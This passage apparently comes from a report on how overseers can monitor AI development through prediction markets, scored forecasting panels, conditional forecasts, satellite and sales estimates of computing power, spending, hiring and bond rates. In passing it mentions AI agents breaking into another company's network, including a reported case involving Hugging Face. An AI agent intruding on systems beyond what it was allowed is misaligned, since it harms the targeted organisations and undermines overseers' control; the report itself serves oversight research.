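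The proposers want contracts on employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead. The contracts would settle on figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes yearly estimates for about 830 occupations. They also want contracts on AI capabilities, partly because comparing the two sets of prices would be informative. For example, if traders expected rapid gains in capability but little change in employment, they would probably expect employers to adopt AI slowly.

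Such markets do not exist partly because firms have shown little demand for insurance against AI's effects on labour. Long contracts also tie up money. Suppose a five-year contract costs 75 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 85. Her expected return is 13% over five years, while a savings account paying 4% a year would return 22%. Unless the exchange pays interest, she has no reason to correct the price.

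The proposers suggest that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists pay to get trading started. A sponsor could stake money on both sides of a contract, as Hanson's market maker does automatically, or pay other people to post offers that make trading easier, which Polymarket already supports. The traders who set the price would still be risking their own money. The proposers do not know how much sponsorship would be enough, and they acknowledge that prices can mislead if traders use contracts as insurance or copy each other. In a comment below the proposal, a reader who trades adds that sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies high confidence but contains little new information.

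The choice of sponsor matters to an overseer because private money may go to measurement that suits commercial ends, a problem Whittlestone and Clark foresaw. An AI company might pay for a market on bookkeepers' wages, but it has much less reason to pay for one on whether its own agents will break into another company's network. Public or philanthropic money would be safer for questions like that.

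*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short online essay, makes the more ambitious argument that markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI companies, because they combine public information with private information drawn from insiders. Suppose a contract on whether a company will announce a dangerous capability this year trades at 20 cents, and employees who have seen the test results start buying. If the price jumps to 60 cents, a regulator has a reason to call the company, even though nobody has published anything. The essay cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024 as a case where market prices influenced a major political decision.

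This would address the overseer's central problem, but the essay doesn't test it in AI, and it depends on insiders being willing and allowed to trade. The essay acknowledges that markets might leak dangerous information, that companies might change their behaviour for the worse if they expected leaks, and that employees with inside knowledge might grow richer at everyone else's expense. A price also wouldn't show why somebody was worried, so the regulator in the example would still have to ask the company.

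### Paying forecasters for honest probabilities

An overseer can avoid trading by asking chosen people for probabilities and paying them according to the results. The payment formula has to reward honest reports. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes.

The most common example is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, her expected score is:

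p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

She cannot change the last term, p(1 − p), which reflects her own uncertainty. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so she should report p. If she believes 70%, an honest report gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting either 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

The organiser must square the difference between forecast and outcome, because forecasters would learn to exaggerate if the penalty were the plain difference. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain it would happen.

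Hanson built his market maker from another proper rule, which scores a forecast using the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Each trader in effect receives the score for her own forecast and pays the score for the previous one. The trader who moved the price from 50 to 80 cents made 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), which is the same $47.

### How forecasting panels work

A panel's answers form a *structured forecast*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. LEAP started with support from Open Philanthropy, which granted $1,071,000 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

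The institute looked for computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers whom policymakers might consult anyway. It found them through citation counts, conference papers, company funding data and staff lists. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the public.

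Each month the panellists receive background data, answer five or six questions, and explain their reasoning. For a yes-or-no event they give a probability. For a quantity they usually give a middle estimate, a low estimate that they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high estimate that they think has a 25% chance of being too low. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. The institute scores probabilities with the Brier score and estimates of quantities with other proper scoring rules.

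A panel records disagreement that a single market price might hide. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts put the figure at 9% or less and another quarter at 30% or more. An official can see this spread in the panel's results and look up the experts' reasons.

The results depend on who replies. Murphy and colleagues found that 18% of the people they invited worked at leading AI laboratories, but only 8% of respondents did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups barely changed the main results, but weighting cannot recover what the missing laboratory staff know. Some panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information. LEAP is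 therefore better suited to collecting expert judgement than to uncovering company secrets.

Anyone can submit a probability on Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines the submissions. The proposal for job markets dismissed Metaculus's contests on employment as having few participants and small rewards. A Metaculus employee replied in a comment that the site's tournament on AI and jobs offers $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for useful comments. Metaculus also pays a team of professional forecasters, chosen from the top 0.2% of its community, to publish predictions and reasons. The criticism of the rewards still has some merit, since the whole accuracy prize would cover a year's pay for only 15 of LEAP's experts.

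Prizes also need careful design. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain that forecasters do best by reporting truthfully when organisers pay them their proper scores, but that a contest that rewards only the winner can encourage exaggeration. If a hundred people all believe 70% and report it, none stands out, so someone who wants the prize may do better by reporting 95% and hoping to be lucky. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers carry this risk.

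Finding good forecasters takes time as well. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that will be settled within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This is practical for elections and product releases, but many questions that matter to AI overseers take years to settle. Organisers have to hope that people who are good at short-term questions are also good at long-term ones. LEAP is meant to test whether they are.

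A forecasting panel no longer needs human members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several leading AI models to research and forecast catastrophic risks every week, with reasons and sources. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The low cost of AI forecasters would let an overseer ask hundreds of narrow questions that could never attract enough traders for a market.

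### Comparing policies with conditional forecasts

A plain forecast is not enough for a regulator to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that someone who learns an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They think this partly explains why decision-makers have underused forecasts, and they recommend asking how the forecast would differ under each option.

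A *conditional market* applies this idea to trading. Suppose a legislature is considering a law requiring independent testing of AI models. An overseer opens two markets on whether a serious AI incident will happen in the next two years. Trades in one market stand only if the law passes, and trades in the other stand only if it fails. The exchange refunds all trades that don't stand.

The refund lets traders ignore the chance that the law will pass. Suppose a contract in the first market costs 12 cents and a trader thinks the probability of an incident would be 15% with the law in force. If the law passes, she gains 3 cents on average. If it fails, she gets her 12 cents back. She should keep buying until the price reaches 15 cents, however likely she thinks the law is to pass. If the prices settle at 15 cents with the law and 22 cents without it, the regulator can weigh the seven-point difference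 against the cost of testing.

But the refund also weakens the incentive to trade. If the law has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the average gain of 3 cents shrinks to 0.3 cents. Alexander adds that exchanges have been slow to offer conditional markets because refunds are a nuisance and the questions attract fewer customers than sport.

Hanson's logarithmic rule suits these markets particularly well. He proved that it lets a trader bet on an incident *given* the law without changing the market's estimate of the probability that the law will pass. He also proved that no other market scoring rule always does this when there are three or more possible outcomes. Once a sponsor has paid for the basic questions, covering every combination of them does not increase the maximum expected subsidy, but it can require a very large amount of computing.

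In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed giving markets a formal place in government. Elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and speculators would determine which policies were likely to raise it. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy does "a pretty bad job" of combining information, so he would reform that part and leave the choice of values alone. A regulator could adopt a milder version by treating conditional prices as advice.

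The prices can mislead even when they are used only as advice, because the policy does not necessarily cause the difference between two conditional forecasts. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue afterwards, so a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. The same thing could easily happen in AI policy, where officials often act because they have seen worrying evidence.

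Suppose, with invented numbers, that current models are equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Officials have seen confidential evidence, so the testing law has an 80% chance of passing if the models are dangerous and a 20% chance if they are not. Testing reduces the risk of an incident in both cases, from 30% to 20% with dangerous models and from 10% to 5% with safer ones. But if the law passes, the models are probably dangerous, and the risk of an incident is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%. If the law fails, the models are probably safer, and the risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%. Perfectly accurate traders would therefore put a higher price on an incident with the law than without it, and a regulator who mistook that difference for the law's effect would reject a law that reduces the risk.

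One remedy is to include the hidden facts in the question by asking for separate forecasts for dangerous and safer models. Ten such yes-or-no facts would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but, as Alexander notes, feasible for AI systems. Their skill at such conditional forecasts is unproven. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

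LEAP already collects conditional forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures suggest that experts associate faster progress with greater risk, but they don't show that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by eight percentage points, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more intense competition between countries.

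### Writing a question that can be settled

The same LEAP survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the order made two leading models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), a discussion with a former government lawyer, describes the controls as "unprecedented". But the order did not count under LEAP's rule, because Anthropic had already released the models.

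LEAP's wording was reasonable for someone who wanted to know whether governments would act before a release. An overseer interested in any forced withdrawal would need a broader question, such as this invented one:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the US federal government, the UK government or the European Commission issue a binding order that keeps a general-purpose AI model off the public market for at least seven consecutive days, and give safety or security as a reason? The question resolves yes if the government publishes such an order or publicly confirms it. The order counts whether or not the company has already released the model. An order that bars only some customers counts if the company withdraws the model from everyone to comply. A voluntary delay by the company does not count. If no order has met these conditions by 31 January 2028, the question resolves no.

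The rule specifies the governments, dates, minimum duration and acceptable evidence, and it covers the case that LEAP's question excluded. But it would still produce the wrong answer if the order were secret, or if a court suspended the order after six days and the overseer cared about the attempt. Traders might also argue over whether a company withdrew a model to comply or for commercial reasons. Each extra condition prevents one dispute but moves the question a little further from what the overseer wanted to know.

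The job-market proposal sets four requirements for a good contract: people can check the outcome, the data will keep appearing in the same form, no trader can easily manipulate the result, and enough people care about it to trade. A question about whether AI *caused* a fall in employment fails the first requirement, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI. A question about official employment figures meets that requirement, but its answer doesn't show whether AI caused any change.

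The requirement for stable data is especially hard to meet in AI oversight. The proposers rule out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosures, and this excludes many of the facts overseers most want, such as how much research a developer has automated. Markets and panels may therefore need reporting laws to provide the data that settles their questions. California's anonymised yearly summaries of safety incidents could settle questions about the industry as a whole, but not about a particular company.

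Forecasters can also misread a question that looks clear. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question on AI use in schools because so many people had misunderstood it. Another question asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after readers noticed the difference. The two figures can differ. For example, a panellist who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress might expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to claim it mistakenly if it does not. Her best estimate of the share would then be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%.

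The institute chose the roundabout wording because people can count votes but may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Questions about the most serious risks are even harder to settle. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will become extinct, so the price of such a contract would stay near zero whatever traders believed. Tetlock et al. (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting contests suit such risks poorly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They recommend also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements.

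Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this method, called *reciprocal scoring*, on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of scoring. Those scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who were not scored. This is encouraging evidence that the method makes people think carefully. But the method cannot protect a panel from a shared mistake, because forecasters who hold the same false belief will predict each other well.

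## The case for reading chip purchases, spending and hiring

Reporting laws and forecasting panels work only if people cooperate. A developer in Beijing can ignore a statute passed in Sacramento, and laboratory staff can decline to join a panel. But nobody can train a leading AI model without buying or renting thousands of specialised chips, housing them in buildings with a large power supply, and paying people to run them. Supporters of passive signals think overseers should start with the traces this activity leaves.

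Chip purchases, spending and hiring already leave traces, so no legislature has to act, and the traces cover companies and countries that would refuse to report. They are also expensive to fake, whereas a false statement in a report costs nothing unless someone catches it. An AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, according to the *Methodology* for the research group Epoch AI's database of data centres. About $12 billion of that pays for land, buildings and utility works. A company that wanted to look 100 megawatts larger could leave out the chips, but it would still have to spend about $1.2 billion on the shell.

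*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute suits this purpose better than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free, whereas chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. General-purpose models also improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute to train them. The paper therefore suggests that governments use public information about compute to identify which companies and countries could build the most capable systems, now and in the next few years.

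### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses executives' remarks to investors to split that revenue among Nvidia's products, then divides each share by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold. The revenue figure is reliable because securities law requires Nvidia to report it. The price is less reliable because Nvidia does not publish what large customers pay. For 2024, the *Methodology* puts the price of an H100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, at $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion in H100 sales could mean anywhere from about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

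Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check outside estimates. He said that by October 2025, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is about 2% too low, but a Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times as much computing as an H100, so the shortfall in computing power is about 7%. That is a good result for an outside estimate, although the Hopper figure is a weaker test because the analysts had adjusted some of their prices with Huang's numbers in mind.

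Other chipmakers reveal less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its TPU figures on Broadcom's remarks about revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it relies on other analysts' counts. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

The method is quick. By 4 November 2026, the analysts had estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the computing power of those chips at 2 million *H100-equivalents* (the number of H100s that could match their peak calculations per second), double the figure three months earlier. California law did not require the first yearly summary of safety incidents until two months after that date.

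Sales figures show how many chips exist but not who has them. Analysts can assign many of the chips to the largest technology companies, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership puts the rest in a category called "Other", without a full breakdown. A seller's accounts also don't show where smuggled chips end up.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Analysts locate chips by looking for the buildings that house them. From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse, but it usually also has large cooling units, a row of emergency diesel generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports and permit records, then buys detailed satellite images of them. Free images from a European satellite are too coarse to show a cooling fan, but they are frequent enough to show roughly when land was cleared and a roof was built.

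The cooling units matter most because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The analysts used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how cooling capacity relates to the number and size of the fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The analysts estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the photograph. The water flow through the towers, as given in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

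Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American operators usually need an air-quality permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. The application may also show how many buildings the company plans, which gives an overseer a year or more of warning. But plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly install backup generators that cover only part of their power use.

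Satellite images matter more where companies and officials publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. The analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because it was complete and moving fans had left coloured smears in the image. For another building, in May 2026, they also considered the cars parked outside. By August 2026 they estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, figures that no American or European reporting law would have produced.

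The estimates can be badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook the cooling units for a more powerful type and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips. When the analysts had other figures for comparison, their cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But they had tuned the model on some of the same figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

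Coverage is also incomplete. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database held 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a significant amount. An agency trying to fill the gaps would need people who can read satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the published method does not explain in detail how to read them, and SemiAnalysis, a company with a similar model, sells its results privately.

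### From megawatts to computing power

OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, shows how analysts estimate computing capacity from power. Epoch AI gathered six estimates of how much power each of the site's eight buildings can use, some from companies and others from its own models of the cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

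Only part of that power reaches the computing equipment, because cooling and electrical losses take the rest. The analysts usually assume that a site's total power is 1.4 times what its computing equipment uses, or 1.2 times for the most efficient operators, such as Google and Amazon. They also need to know how much power each chip draws. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,833 watts for an Nvidia B200 chip and its share of the server, which rises to about 2,090 watts when multiplied by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment. Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100s.

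| Step | Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of one building | Range of the six sources | 139 MW | 147 MW | 190 MW |
| Power of the site | Eight similar buildings | 1,112 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,520 MW |
| Power for computing equipment | Total power is 1.4 times as much | 794 MW | 840 MW | 1,086 MW |
| Number of chips | All B200s, at 2,090 watts each | 380,000 | 402,000 | 519,000 |
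| H100-equivalents | 2.53 per chip | 0.96 million | 1.02 million | 1.31 million |

The central result is very close to the 1.019 million in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which starts from a slightly lower 824 megawatts and assumes a mixture of B200s and newer B300s. But the range in the table reflects only the disagreement about each building's power. The allowance for other computing equipment, set here at 1.14, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35. If every error were in the same direction, the result could be as low as 0.8 million or as high as 1.5 million. That is unlikely, and an overseer could tell even from that range that Abilene is one of the largest AI sites in the world.

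The type of chip can matter more than the power. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 21% of Abilene's power in megawatts, but only 8% of its computing capacity in H100-equivalents. An intelligence agency that counted cooling fans to estimate power and assumed both sites used the same chips would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

Construction also lets analysts make forecasts they can check within months. When four of Abilene's buildings were running, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* projected that the site would reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026. By 1 November the analysts listed it at about that size. This mainly confirms their forecast of the building schedule, because they used the same kind of model to calculate the capacity both times.

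### Which developer uses the chips

An overseer usually cares about a company rather than a building, and outsiders studying a company depend more on what it chooses to reveal. Most leading developers rent at least some of their computing power or share it with a parent company, so even a well-studied building may have an unknown tenant. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative", and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names the Chinese company ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips at a site in Inner Mongolia.

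OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published its total capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a short delay, and converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It also divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025, $16.3 billion, by the price of renting chips, which gave 1.64 million. For 2024, however, the spending method gave 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

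The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The main source on its power capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's total. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was only 42% of OpenAI's, which could mean the memo was wrong, Anthropic used cheaper chips, or most of its growth came late in the year. Satellite evidence provides a partial check. Amazon built a large campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and the analysts estimate that it held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

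Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
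| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These figures are good enough to show that OpenAI had far more computing power than SpaceXAI, but not whether it had more than Google DeepMind, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses. Requiring Google to report one figure, DeepMind's share of those chips, would settle the question.

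Industry totals are a poor substitute for company figures. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Its capacity roughly quadrupled that year, while Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new capacity added worldwide was growing about 2.5-fold a year. An overseer who assumed that OpenAI was growing with the industry would have greatly underestimated its growth.

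### What computing power leaves out

Computing capacity is most useful for showing what a developer could not have done. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption. It would need about four years to reach the threshold. At the same 40%, the chips at Abilene would need about a day and a half. An overseer could safely ignore the first company, unless it was renting chips elsewhere, but would learn almost nothing from Abilene's capacity about what OpenAI was doing there.

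The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which relied on reported figures because photographs could not show the division. Sastry and colleagues note that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, while chips used for training mostly read data stored on site. But the data centre's operators are the ones who can see that traffic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's stock of chips from outside, has a similar limit. It proposes requiring companies that provide computing power to identify their customers, which would be a purpose-built mechanism.

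Capacity also leaves out efficiency. H100-equivalents measure the hardware's theoretical peak speed, but developers differ in how close they get to it and how good their training methods are. If two companies have identical data centres but one needs half as much compute to reach a given level of capability, that company can build the stronger model, and their capacity figures will not show the difference. Sastry and colleagues also warn that specialised models, such as ones for military use, could pose serious risks while using too little compute for monitoring to detect.

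The largest gap in what these signals show is safety. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and one that skips the tests buy the same chips from the same supplier. The purchase is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is no evidence of whether the developer tests its models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nothing about OpenAI's power supply or cooling equipment could have alerted an outsider.

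For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues call public compute data "insufficient on its own" when governments need a high degree of visibility. They discuss adding compulsory reports from cloud providers and an international register of AI chips. They also cite the Cold War as a reason to be careful with estimates of a rival's strength. American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and the supposed "missile gap" created political pressure to build more American ones. An inflated estimate of Chinese computing power could have a similar effect, so analysts who publish such estimates should include the ranges.

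### Spending as a forecast

Capital spending shows how much data centre capacity will exist in a year or two. Large technology firms were investing $300 billion a year by 2025. If they spent it all on AI data centres, at about $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for nearly 8 gigawatts. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

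Some people treat spending on AI as a kind of forecast, because companies that invest this much presumably expect AI to become extremely valuable. Sarma and colleagues call this the "market weight signal" and compare today's spending with the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists. The most ambitious project of that period, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology firms now invest about 600 times as much in a single year. A chief executive who builds data centres for powerful AI stands to lose tens of billions of dollars if that AI doesn't arrive, far more than one who only predicts it.

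But the signal suffers from the circularity that Sarma and colleagues warn about, in which bold forecasts and heavy spending seem to justify each other. A company that has promised investors powerful AI within two years has to build data centres to keep the promise credible, and can then cite them as proof that it was serious.

Rivalry also makes spending harder to interpret, because a company might spend heavily on AI even if its managers doubt that it will transform their market soon. As an example with invented figures, suppose they put the chance at 5% but would lose $2 trillion if it happened and a rival got there first. Their expected loss from staying out is $100 billion, so spending $60 billion to prevent that loss is worthwhile. Managers who put the chance at 50% would spend the money too. An outsider who sees the spending can infer only that the managers' estimate is above 3%, where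 the expected loss equals the $60 billion cost.

Suppose 95% of companies that expect a transformation would spend this much, and so would 80% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so the spending raises an initial estimate of 50% that the managers expect a transformation to only 54%. A second company's spending adds even less if it is mainly a response to the first company's.

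A few very large companies have enormous amounts of capital and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few other investments that look as attractive. Their willingness to spend $300 billion may therefore reflect how much money they have as well as what they believe about AI.

That explanation may become less important as the companies run short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Companies in that position must draw down savings or persuade lenders and shareholders to provide more money. Outside investors would then judge the plans too, though many of them read the same predictions. Bond and share prices may show these investors' views more directly than the spending does. Capital spending is strong evidence of how much computing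 power companies will have, but much weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do with it.

### Job advertisements and staff profiles

Developers also leave public traces when they recruit. Sastry and colleagues include the growth of AI talent among the trends governments could use to forecast progress. Data companies collect advertisements from job sites and employers' own pages, remove duplicates, and record the employer, location, occupation and skills. Others collect the career histories people post on professional networking sites, which show who joined a company, from where, and when they left.

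Economists have used both kinds of data to measure the spread of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) studied nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They found that workplaces whose employees did tasks that AI could plausibly perform posted more jobs requiring AI skills, cut back on other recruitment, and changed the skills they asked for in the remaining jobs. They detected no effect on total employment or wages in the occupations and industries most exposed to AI.

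*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much individual companies invest in AI, which most company accounts do not show. It scores each skill listed in job advertisements by how often it appears alongside core AI skills such as machine learning. A programming tool would score 0.8 if 800 of every 1,000 advertisements that mention it also mention a core AI skill, while spreadsheets might score only 0.002. An advertisement whose skills have a high average score counts as an AI job. The researchers then looked for similar terms in employees' career histories to estimate the share of AI workers at each company. Companies where this share rose more also grew faster, mainly by developing new products.

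This shows that hiring data can reveal investment that companies do not report. But both studies left technology companies out of their main analysis, because the researchers wanted to study businesses that use AI rather than those that sell it. Neither study was designed to measure what frontier developers plan or how many people they employ on safety.

An overseer could adapt the methods to those questions. A developer that starts recruiting specialists in biological weapons may be preparing to test a model for dangerous knowledge. Job advertisements for engineers at a particular site could help identify a data centre's tenant. Career histories could show whether safety researchers were leaving faster than other staff, and whether the company was replacing them.

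Such data would be difficult to interpret. Suppose an outsider finds 90 people with "safety" in their job titles at a developer one year and 60 the next. The company may have cut its safety work by a third, or it may have moved those people into product teams, given them new titles, or automated some of their tasks. Some employees don't keep public profiles, and in a team of 90, missing a few people noticeably changes the count. "Safety" can also mean anything from keeping a model under human control to filtering rude language.

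Hiring signals also vary in how much they cost to fake. Paying 30 more safety researchers would cost a company millions of dollars a year, but advertising 30 jobs costs very little, and the company need not fill them. Career histories are therefore better evidence than job advertisements, although they appear only after people have started work. An overseer would have to ask the company or its employees what those people do all day and whether managers listen to them.

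## Do bond and share prices reveal what investors expect from AI?

Capital spending mostly reflects the views of a few technology companies. Far more people trade US government bonds, and some of them lend for 30 years, so they have reason to think about the economy of the 2050s. If these investors expected AI to transform the economy or destroy it, the interest rates they accept should change. An overseer could check those rates every day, for free, without any AI company's cooperation.

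### Why AI might raise interest rates

In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect either explosive growth or extinction will save less. Saving does little for someone who expects to be far richer in ten years, and nothing for someone who expects to be dead by then. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, which pushes up the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation.

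They give an extreme example. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise her income will stay the same. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, so she should borrow. She would want to borrow until the interest rate reached 100%, when she would owe $20 and expect to repay $10 on average.

The essay grew into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which adds a term for uncertainty. With the extinction risk written separately, the formula is:

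r = ρ + δ + σg − ½σ²V

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. V is the variance of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is, and σ measures how much people want to spread their consumption evenly over time. The last term is negative because people save more as a precaution when they are unsure about the future.

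Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and σ at 1, and leave out extinction and uncertainty. With these assumptions, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. They chose 30% because some researchers use it as the threshold for AI-driven explosive growth. In their data on inflation-linked bonds, real rates never exceeded 5%.

The same formula shows why a high rate would be hard to interpret. A rate of 6% could mean that investors expect 5% growth and no risk of human extinction, or 2% growth and a 3% annual risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues found the same problem in a fuller model. When they raised the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100%, the 30-year interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

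Greater uncertainty about growth can also hide a rise in expected growth. If σ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. But if investors were certain about growth before and now see it as having a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the added uncertainty lowers the rate by two points, cancelling the increase.

### What low rates seemed to show

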